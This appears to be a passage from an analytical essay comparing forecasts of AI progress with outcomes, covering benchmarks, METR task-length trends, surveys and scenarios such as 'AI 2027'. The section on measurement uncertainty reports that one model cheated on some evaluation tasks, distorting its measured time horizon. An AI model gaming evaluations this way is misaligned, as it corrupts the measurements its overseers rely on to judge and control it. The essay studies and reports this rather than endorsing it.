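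Superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts in nine months, but still expected slightly less impact. In the 2022 tournament, they also raised their benchmark forecasts after one striking result. Willingness to revise is useful in a field that changes this fast, but superforecasters also had further to move, so their larger revision doesn't show that they respond better to evidence.

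### Hard coding problems

Few of the panel's questions have resolved, but some concern records that can only rise, so a forecast can prove too low before its date arrives. One such question is about the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro. According to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*, the benchmark's creators collect contest problems before solutions appear online, so that a model cannot have memorised the answers. When the benchmark came out in 2025, leading models without outside tools solved none of its "hard" problems.

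Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on those hard problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reached the 2030 figure about five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the model scored 33% on the set of problems from the third quarter of 2025.

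Todd gives an even higher score of 53% by the end of 2025. The gap is probably due to the small number of problems. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the hard set had only 15, so a score of 33% means five correct answers and 53% means eight. Both figures are right if another system solved three more problems shortly after GPT-5.2's result. There is a small chance that Todd's figure belongs to a different category, because the best models had also scored 53% on the medium-difficulty problems when the benchmark came out.

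Either figure is well above the forecast of 14%, or about two problems out of 15. But luck matters in such a short test. A model that could really solve only 14% of such problems would get five or more right about one time in twenty, and developers test many models. The answer is also based on the best score, so a worse result on a later set of problems would not lower it. A forecaster who noticed the short test and this rule would have had reason to give a higher number, even without knowing how engineers train models.

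The same reader noted that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the number that the leading models could solve collectively. That makes the advance look smaller than a jump from one to five, though a single model that solves five problems is more useful than several that each solve one.

Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave forecasts that were much too low on this question, so it doesn't separate the groups well. Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026 and says this was well above each group's average.

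### The length of tasks that AI can complete

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of tasks that AI would be able to complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with software tasks that take human experts a known amount of time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds about 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

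The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 among experts and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd dates the same milestone to April, presumably because he counts from the model's release.

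The public's forecast was therefore already too low with almost eight months to go, and the other two groups had expected only about 20 more minutes of progress. In October, Todd wrote that his forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year seemed on track. If he is right, all three medians will have been too low by far more than the six-minute difference between experts and superforecasters.

The groups disagreed much more about later years. The experts' short-term forecast implies that the horizon would double about every seven months from April to December. At that rate it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert gave 2030. The superforecasters' short-term forecast also implies autumn 2027, but they gave 2028. The public's implies the end of 2027, but they gave 2037. Each group seems to have expected progress to slow after 2026, with the public expecting by far the sharpest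 slowdown.

Some of this inconsistency may come from the wording, since one question asked for a length of time and the other for a year. In the surveys of machine learning researchers, a similar change in how the question was asked moved forecasts by decades. But some panellists did extend the trend. In the first survey, one expert argued that METR's results implied a four- to tenfold improvement each year, which would have AI systems doing weeks or months of work by the late 2020s.

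### AI as a forecaster

The panel also predicted when AI would forecast better than superforecasters. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the institute, compares AI systems with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction sites. In early 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2033.

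In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on the questions from prediction sites, which depend more on judgment about unusual events. This likely tie does not establish when AI will outperform superforecasters, but it suggests that the superforecasters' date was the most realistic of the three.

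The superforecasters' better forecast may reflect knowledge of the test more than knowledge of AI. The question was about their own work, so they had a practitioner's knowledge of it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many of those who expected an early AI win also thought it would mean little. They pointed out that AI systems have an advantage on data-heavy questions, and that developers enter new systems so often that one may eventually win by luck.

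Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, also disputes the tie. In *Not So Fast*, the company objects that the human score dates from July 2024 and comes from individuals who worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare people and AI systems that answered different questions, and accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

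### Use at work and company revenue

AI revenue and the use of AI at work also grew faster than the panel expected. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but that it had already reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July. He also reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025, but that the actual figure was 5.7%.

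The forecast about work was wrong partly because participants were given bad data. The institute had shown them a starting figure of 2% for November 2024, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint of 4.1%. Someone who saw 2% and answered 4% was predicting that use would double. If the later figures are comparable, use rose by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%. In that case, forecasters underestimated how much people were using AI but overestimated how quickly that use would grow.

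### Questions about what the panel will later say

Some questions about AI have no obvious official answer, so the institute asks participants to predict what the panel itself will conclude. In the first survey, it described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. Participants predicted what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality.

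The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. Murphy and colleagues originally reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to receive 55% of the vote may be almost certain the candidate will win.

Two people with very different expectations of AI progress could both answer 24%. One might think there is a 25% chance of a dramatic advance, after which 80% of the panel would choose "rapid", and that only 5% would choose it otherwise, which averages to about 24%. The other might be sure that progress will be moderate and that 24% of the panel will exaggerate it by choosing "rapid".

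The critics also noted that panellists must choose one of the three scenarios even if none fits well. A vote for "rapid" in 2030 would mean only that this description was the closest, and many of its details might still be wrong.

The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report in November 2025, about two weeks after publication. The corrected version states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The public's average answer was 26%, which means only that the public expected slightly more panellists to choose that scenario. Before the correction, this difference had looked like a rare case of the public expecting faster progress than experts.

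The spring 2026 survey used a similar method for artificial general intelligence, which it defined as an affordable AI system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. This time, participants gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. If the panel reaches agreement, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These are still forecasts of opinion, so if the panel were slow to recognise an advance, the correct date would be later than the advance itself.

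### Todd's ranking of the groups

Todd's October 2026 article ranks AI experts above superforecasters and the public, but it is an informal review that does not calculate a score for each group. It covers only a handful of questions, several of which depend on the same improvement in language models. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and the article mostly assesses his own forecasts. He counts three of his formal forecasts as within his stated range and two as much too slow.

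The ranking fits the 2022 tournament and the panel's early surveys, in which experts usually expected more progress than superforecasters. It fits the 2026 surveys less well, because superforecasters gave a slightly longer time horizon for the end of the year than experts did, and an earlier date for AI to win on ForecastBench. The public still seems to belong at the bottom on both questions.

Todd's ranking also treats the panel's practitioners, economists and policy specialists as one group. Murphy and colleagues plan to compare the accuracy of the four expert groups as more questions resolve. The question about driverless taxis' share of trips in 2027 will be a clearer test of experts against superforecasters, because it produced one of the widest gaps between the two groups. A randomly chosen expert gave a higher forecast than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 72% of the time.

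## Extrapolating the trend: benchmark scores and task length

Extrapolating a trend takes almost no effort, so practitioners and professional forecasters need to beat it to justify theirs. In the 2022 tournament, neither group's individual forecasters beat it over the full set of resolved questions, but only a few of those questions concerned AI. More recent data on task length and a large survey about 2025 show how well trend lines predict AI progress specifically.

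### Fitting and extending a line

A forecaster first chooses a measure with several past values, such as the best score on a benchmark, and plots the values on a scale where steady progress forms a straight line. The remaining steps are mechanical. The forecaster fits the line, extends it to the date in question, converts the result back to the original units and states how far off it could be.

Raw percentages make a poor scale because they cannot go above 100%. Forecasters can instead convert a score p, written as a fraction, into log-odds:

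log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it, with no upper or lower limit. A rise from 2% to 4% increases the log-odds by 0.71, close to the 0.81 increase for a rise from 10% to 20%. A rise from 10% to 12% increases them by only 0.20, although it adds the same two percentage points as the rise from 2% to 4%.

People who add percentage points therefore forecast too low when a benchmark is new and scores are poor. Suppose the best score goes from 2% to 4% in a year. Adding two points a year gives 14% five years later, while extending a straight line in log-odds gives 60%. Todd names this mistake as one of two reasons his early forecasts were too low, and says he had corrected both by the end of 2025.

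On FrontierMath, for example, the best score was 2% when the benchmark came out in November 2024 and about 41% at the end of 2025. Extending that trend linearly in percentage points gives just under 70% for September 2026, and extending it linearly in log-odds gives just under 90%. The actual score was 94%, according to Todd.

But a forecaster could easily have drawn a different line from the same history. Within a month of the benchmark's release, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. A log-odds line that starts from o3 instead of the 2% gives only 55% for September 2026, so the starting point affected the forecast more than the choice of scale did.

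Extrapolating in log-odds can also produce forecasts that are too high, as it would have on the MATH benchmark after Minerva's leap in 2022. Scores may level off before 100% because some questions are faulty. Epoch AI estimates that SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, probably has an error rate of 5 to 10%. All the models Epoch AI has run on it have together solved only 87% of the problems.

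### How METR measures task length

A benchmark's trend line stops being useful once the benchmark saturates, but task length has no maximum. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to how long the task takes people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success on this curve is 50%. The 80% horizon, defined the same way, is shorter.

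The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works. AI systems usually finish several times faster than a person. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers.

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure in March 2025. They found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On a logarithmic scale, growth of this kind is a straight line. If the horizon is H₀ now and the doubling time is d, then the horizon after a time t is:

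H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

METR found that this exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. It also rejected a curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, and tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

In January 2026 METR repeated the analysis with more tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019. The doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

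### A forecast from April 2026

The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the expert panel began forecasting its year-end value. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would double 1.2 times in the remaining 8.4 months and reach about 3.4 hours (1.5 × 2^1.2). If it doubled every four months, it would double 2.1 times and reach about 6.4 hours. METR's published rates are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds a very similar trend at 80%.

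Assuming that task length doubles every seven months gives the same result as the panel's median expert forecast, although METR had published the faster rates three months earlier. Todd's forecast of 6 hours was close to the result for a four-month doubling time.

The table gives the forecast for the end of 2026 at several rates. The last column instead starts from the Mythos result that METR published while the panel was still answering.

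| Doubling time | Growth per year | From 1.5 hours on 20 April | From 3.1 hours on 8 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (as first published) | 3.3 times | 3.4 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 6.9 times | 5.8 hours | 10.9 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 6.4 hours | 11.9 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 17 times | 11 hours | 20 hours |

The release of one new model nearly doubled every forecast within 18 days. Switching from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time has about the same effect. The record stays level between releases, then jumps, so a forecast that starts from the current record tends to be too low just before a strong release and too high just after one. Starting from the fitted line, which averages over many models, reduces this error.

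METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, includes much longer tasks than before (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months. The one-week figure is presumably a 50% horizon, so it doesn't settle the panel's question about 80%.

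The older 50% figures can be tested against a working week of about 40 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on METR's revised tasks. A year of growth from there gives 17.5 hours with a seven-month doubling time, 37 hours with 131 days and 93 hours with 89 days. The 37-hour forecast was very close, while the other two were each wrong by a factor of more than two. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks during the year.

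Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who has since joined METR, did a similar calculation in January 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she explains that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a 50% horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours in case the recent faster growth continued, with her 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. By March, she thought 24 hours was much too low and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

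### How uncertain the line is

Part of the uncertainty comes from the slope. METR's confidence range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and that alone makes the forecast from April 2026 range between 4.5 and 7.8 hours.

The horizons of the newest models are even less certain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The range is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. It had also estimated the human time for most of its longest tasks instead of measuring it.

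Cheating makes measurement even harder. In June 2026 METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three a sound measurement. If horizons double every four months, the difference between 11 and 71 hours is more than ten months of progress.

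The slope of METR's trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. If METR's times were all twice as long as they should be, correcting them would halve every horizon without changing the slope. But an error that grew with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR had recruited stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

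### Whether progress has sped up

The forecasts for 2026 depended mostly on whether the faster growth since 2024 would continue. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities in general had been improving faster since then. In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether this would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the slow and fast trends, but progress continued on the fast trend.

A forecaster who thinks the seven-month and four-month trends equally likely can convey this better with a range covering both than with a single figure in between. In the example from April 2026, the two trends give about 3.4 and 6.4 hours, so this forecaster should expect a result near one or the other. Splitting the difference with a doubling time of five and a half months gives 4.3 hours, which can hide that expectation.

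The faster growth in task length could be partly due to the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. AI itself had not changed, but lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones made the trend steeper, cutting the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

Fithian (2026) suggests in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that part of the apparent speed-up between 2023 and early 2025 may come from METR's selection of tasks. For AI models, METR's 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than its 2-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading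 models' horizons grew through the easier range during those years.

That cannot explain the later growth, all of which was above the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes when Anthropic released it in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months.

Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, which is that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which every step is the same size, as every degree is on a thermometer. Whether progress is speeding up can therefore depend on the scale. A forecaster can still predict next year's value of a particular measure if its past values follow a regular curve, but a claim that AI as a whole is improving twice as fast needs much more support.

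The trend could also steepen if AI speeds up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times being unsurprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, and they will see the trend steepen only after stronger models come out.

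### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the beginning of 2025, 421 people who followed AI closely took the AI Digest survey, forecasting where AI would be on several measures at the end of the year. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI. Four in five of that group had five years' experience or less, leaving about 60 people with more. This experience may include policy or safety research, so the number of practitioners is unknown.

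The participants also expected unusually fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put at 2047.

The table compares their median forecasts with the results Epoch AI reports. The starting figures include o3's scores, which AI Digest added several weeks after the survey opened.

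| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
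| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The RE-Bench result may be too low, because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have scored higher. A few people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest possible score, apparently without checking for a maximum.

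The SWE-Bench forecast was 7 points too high and the OSWorld forecast was nearly 13 points too low, but in log-odds the two errors are about the same size, 0.55 and 0.57. The Cybench error was the largest in log-odds, at 1.03.

Epoch AI examined the few dozen explanations participants wrote and suggested two causes for the Cybench miss. Some participants argued that the tasks were very hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. This was a reasonable consideration, but it made their forecasts worse.

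Participants' revenue forecasts were also far too low, partly because the starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies' combined revenue rate was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point, but it grew almost fivefold. Only 58% of participants' 80% ranges for revenue included the result, compared with 87% for SWE-Bench Verified and 70% for Cybench.

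Participants had no numerical trend to extend for three other questions, which were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models in cybersecurity, in model autonomy, and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The median forecasts were 60%, 65% and 30%, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. Those forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are very few, but the contrast with the benchmarks suggests that much of the participants' accuracy came from having a trend to follow.

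The survey does not show whether AI experience helped, because Epoch AI did not compare participants with and without it. The only groups it compared were people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 and people who expected this later. The second group forecast the benchmarks slightly more accurately, but the difference could easily be due to chance. AI Digest has opened a 2026 edition, which it can score once the year ends.

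### Whether a trend line needs a practitioner

A practitioner might reply that it takes expertise to know which measure matters and when the trend will change. This is largely right about choosing the measure. METR's staff chose the tasks, built the tests and looked for cheating, so an outsider who extends their trend line relies on practitioners' work. Once METR has published the numbers, though, extending them takes no experience with machine learning.

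Practitioners can also explain what a measure leaves out. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of its employees.

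The gap between trend-based estimates and performance in real work could be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. One estimate, converted from Epoch AI's index, puts the best 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, or about 12 minutes. He also notes objections to the comparison, including that the index may be the wrong measure and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Even if the true gap is much smaller, someone who used METR's trend line to forecast the automation of research jobs would be extending the wrong measure.

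Building and testing AI systems does not make it easy to predict how far they will exceed METR's trend on a particular kind of task. A researcher at Redwood Research, which runs AI safety experiments, had expected AI to manage tasks about 4 times as long as the trend suggests when the work is easy to check and needs few new ideas. After running models on software projects that would take people months or years, he raised his estimate to about 20 times in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). A model can write its own tests for such work and keep correcting its mistakes until it passes them. He had known that easy checking helps companies train models, but had not allowed for how much it also helps a model while it works.

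The same researcher's record is also evidence on whether practitioners can predict when a trend will change. In August 2025, after GPT-5's release, he had measured a doubling time of about 135 days for that year. He thought this might reflect a single jump when o3 came out, with slower progress since. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) therefore forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 3.6 hours on METR's revised tasks, that rate gives about 24 hours by November 2026, while the original seven-month trend gives about 16. His forecast was therefore more accurate than the original trend, but extending his own 135-day measurement would have given about 40 hours, the working week that METR reported.

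The Epoch AI analyst who reviewed the survey had a similar experience with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own benchmark. In May 2025 he expected the best score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. He thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level. The best score was 40.7%, and the survey's median forecast was 40%. He now thinks that the difficulty levels were a poor guide to which problems AI could solve, and that he read too much into o3's sudden success.

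Jacob Steinhardt's correction to the Hypermind forecast in 2022 is the best argument for letting practitioners adjust forecasts, because he based it on techniques that already existed. Redwood's researcher had only a few months of slower growth as evidence, and a reader asked at the time whether he was reading too much into the release of one model.

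## Theorists, scenario writers and company leaders with public track records

Steinhardt forecast benchmark scores, but the best-known AI forecasters usually make broader claims in essays, interviews and podcasts, and they rarely give a probability. Whether such a claim came true can depend on how generously one reads it. A strict reader checks the literal words and the stated date, while a generous reader accepts a claim if its main idea was right, even if it held only in some companies or arrived a little late.

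### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story of how AI might develop up to 2026. He was a theorist who did not build models, and worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he explained that he wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story.

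Kokotajlo developed much of the story by asking what companies could do next with technology they already had. They could turn a model that predicts text into a chatbot, then train it to write notes to itself while it worked on a problem. They could also combine several models that call on and check one another. Kokotajlo called these combinations "bureaucracies", and developers now call them agent frameworks.

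| Prediction | Year given | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pay to talk to chatbots | 2022 | ChatGPT came out in November 2022, with a paid version in February 2023 | Right within months |
| AI revenue can repay training costs in about a year | 2023 | OpenAI's revenue passed a rate of $2 billion a year | Right |
| The chip shortage eases as new factories open | 2024 | The shortage got worse | Wrong |
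| AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as experts | 2025 | Meta's Cicero played at a high level in November 2022 | Over two years too late |
| Developers make models work longer before answering | 2025 | OpenAI released o1, which does this, in September 2024 | A few months too late |
| AI assistants do serious paid work | 2026 | Coding agents were in wide use by early 2026 | Right |
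| AI has not sped up world economic growth | 2026 | No large effect by October 2026 | Right so far |
| The internet splits into political territories with their own AI censorship | 2026 | It did not | Wrong |

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, counting 19 as right, 9 as partly right or unclear and 7 as wrong. The fully right share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. Technical predictions were more accurate than social ones, and the predictions tended to underestimate AI's abilities. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition.

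Another judge could reach different verdicts. The grader ranked the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive. Clara Collier, who went through the essay with Kokotajlo for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the essay mistimed American limits on chip exports to China, which began in late 2022 rather than 2024. But Kokotajlo's essay describes a chip battle as under way in 2024, which was accurate.

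Kokotajlo told Collier that he had reasoned from existing technology and had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. He had also extrapolated trends in model size from Ajeya Cotra's work, which accounts for part of his success. He correctly predicted that useful agents would appear, but he expected companies to train them on games such as Diplomacy, and they used mathematics, programming and web research instead. He now thinks he should have worked out how much it would cost for a model to process video games and how little revenue the games would bring in.

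Kokotajlo was wrong about the chip factories and the wave of AI propaganda. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had, if anything, underestimated how many people would use chatbots. Kokotajlo's essay gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate its Brier score or say how much his mistakes should surprise him.

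### AI 2027

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, worked there on AI governance and left in 2024. He then founded the AI Futures Project, which published a second scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research at a leading company during 2027, and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. Eli Lifland, one of his co-authors, had also forecast in Steinhardt's contest.

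The scenario described the single course of events its authors thought most likely. Todd points out that this is not the same as a median forecast, and the authors' median dates were later. Lifland's median date for an AI that programs better than the best people was 2030. Grading the scenario as if its authors thought 2027 more likely than not means grading a forecast they did not make, although the title makes that mistake easy.

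In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. A pace of 100% means a change took as long as it does in the scenario. At 65%, a year of the scenario's progress takes about 18 months in reality. The table gives three of their comparisons and one of Todd's.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
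| OpenAI is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

The scenario's clearest miss was on programming scores. It expected the best score to rise 13 points from 72% in a few months, but the actual gain was 2.5 points. Its revenue forecast was too low. The authors' overall figure for 2025 was about 65%, which they raised to about 75% in July 2026. Todd cites their later estimate of 70 to 90% and rates the scenario as one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

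These percentages depend heavily on how the results are combined. The 58 to 66% range comes from grouping related predictions into categories before averaging. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. The graph of task length published with the scenario also contained an error. Progress in task length was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace the underlying model would have given without the error. A strict grader would use the published graph, since that is what readers saw.

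Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 held up, according to its writers. As described, companies advertised agents as personal assistants that could order a meal, and those agents struggled to attract users while specialised coding agents spread quickly. The scenario also described the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen.

The authors changed their forecasts several times after publication. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all expected such AI in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

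METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was progressing was the main reason for the November change. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically, a speed-up that came five months ahead of the scenario. Their own forecasting model had badly underestimated the chance of this. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November. In February they had graded the same part of the scenario as behind schedule.

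The new estimate is also uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were 1.3 times, in which case the part due to AI would be only about 1.2 times. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, adds that extra computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. He also argues that faster AI research does not show that AI will soon surpass experts in other fields, where data may be hard to collect.

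The authors revised their forecasts so often that they could be right in one version and wrong in another. If AI replaces human researchers in 2027, the scenario and the November forecast will look accurate and the February medians will look too cautious. A fair score would weight each version by how long the authors held it.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on olympiad gold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated the speed of AI progress in November 2021 and looked for an event that would soon test their views. Yudkowsky, a theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued for years that AI could advance very suddenly. Christiano expected smoother progress. He had led work on language models at OpenAI until early that year and had helped develop training on human feedback, the method later used to produce ChatGPT.

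Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) puts Christiano's probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. Domain experts in the 2022 tournament gave nearly the same figure as Christiano. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in any olympiad from 2022 to 2025.

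In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's statement that the conditions were two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. A reader of Christiano's article reported that Christiano had confirmed that the outcome favoured Yudkowsky.

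The strictest reading of their terms would reverse that verdict, because the challenge they had based those terms on required developers to release the AI publicly before the contest, and neither company did. Yudkowsky had noticed this rule in 2021 and said he was forecasting whether the technical ability would exist. The final criteria Christiano posted on a prediction market did not require a public release either. His 4% forecast about the hardest problem also turned out well, since neither model solved the sixth problem in 2025.

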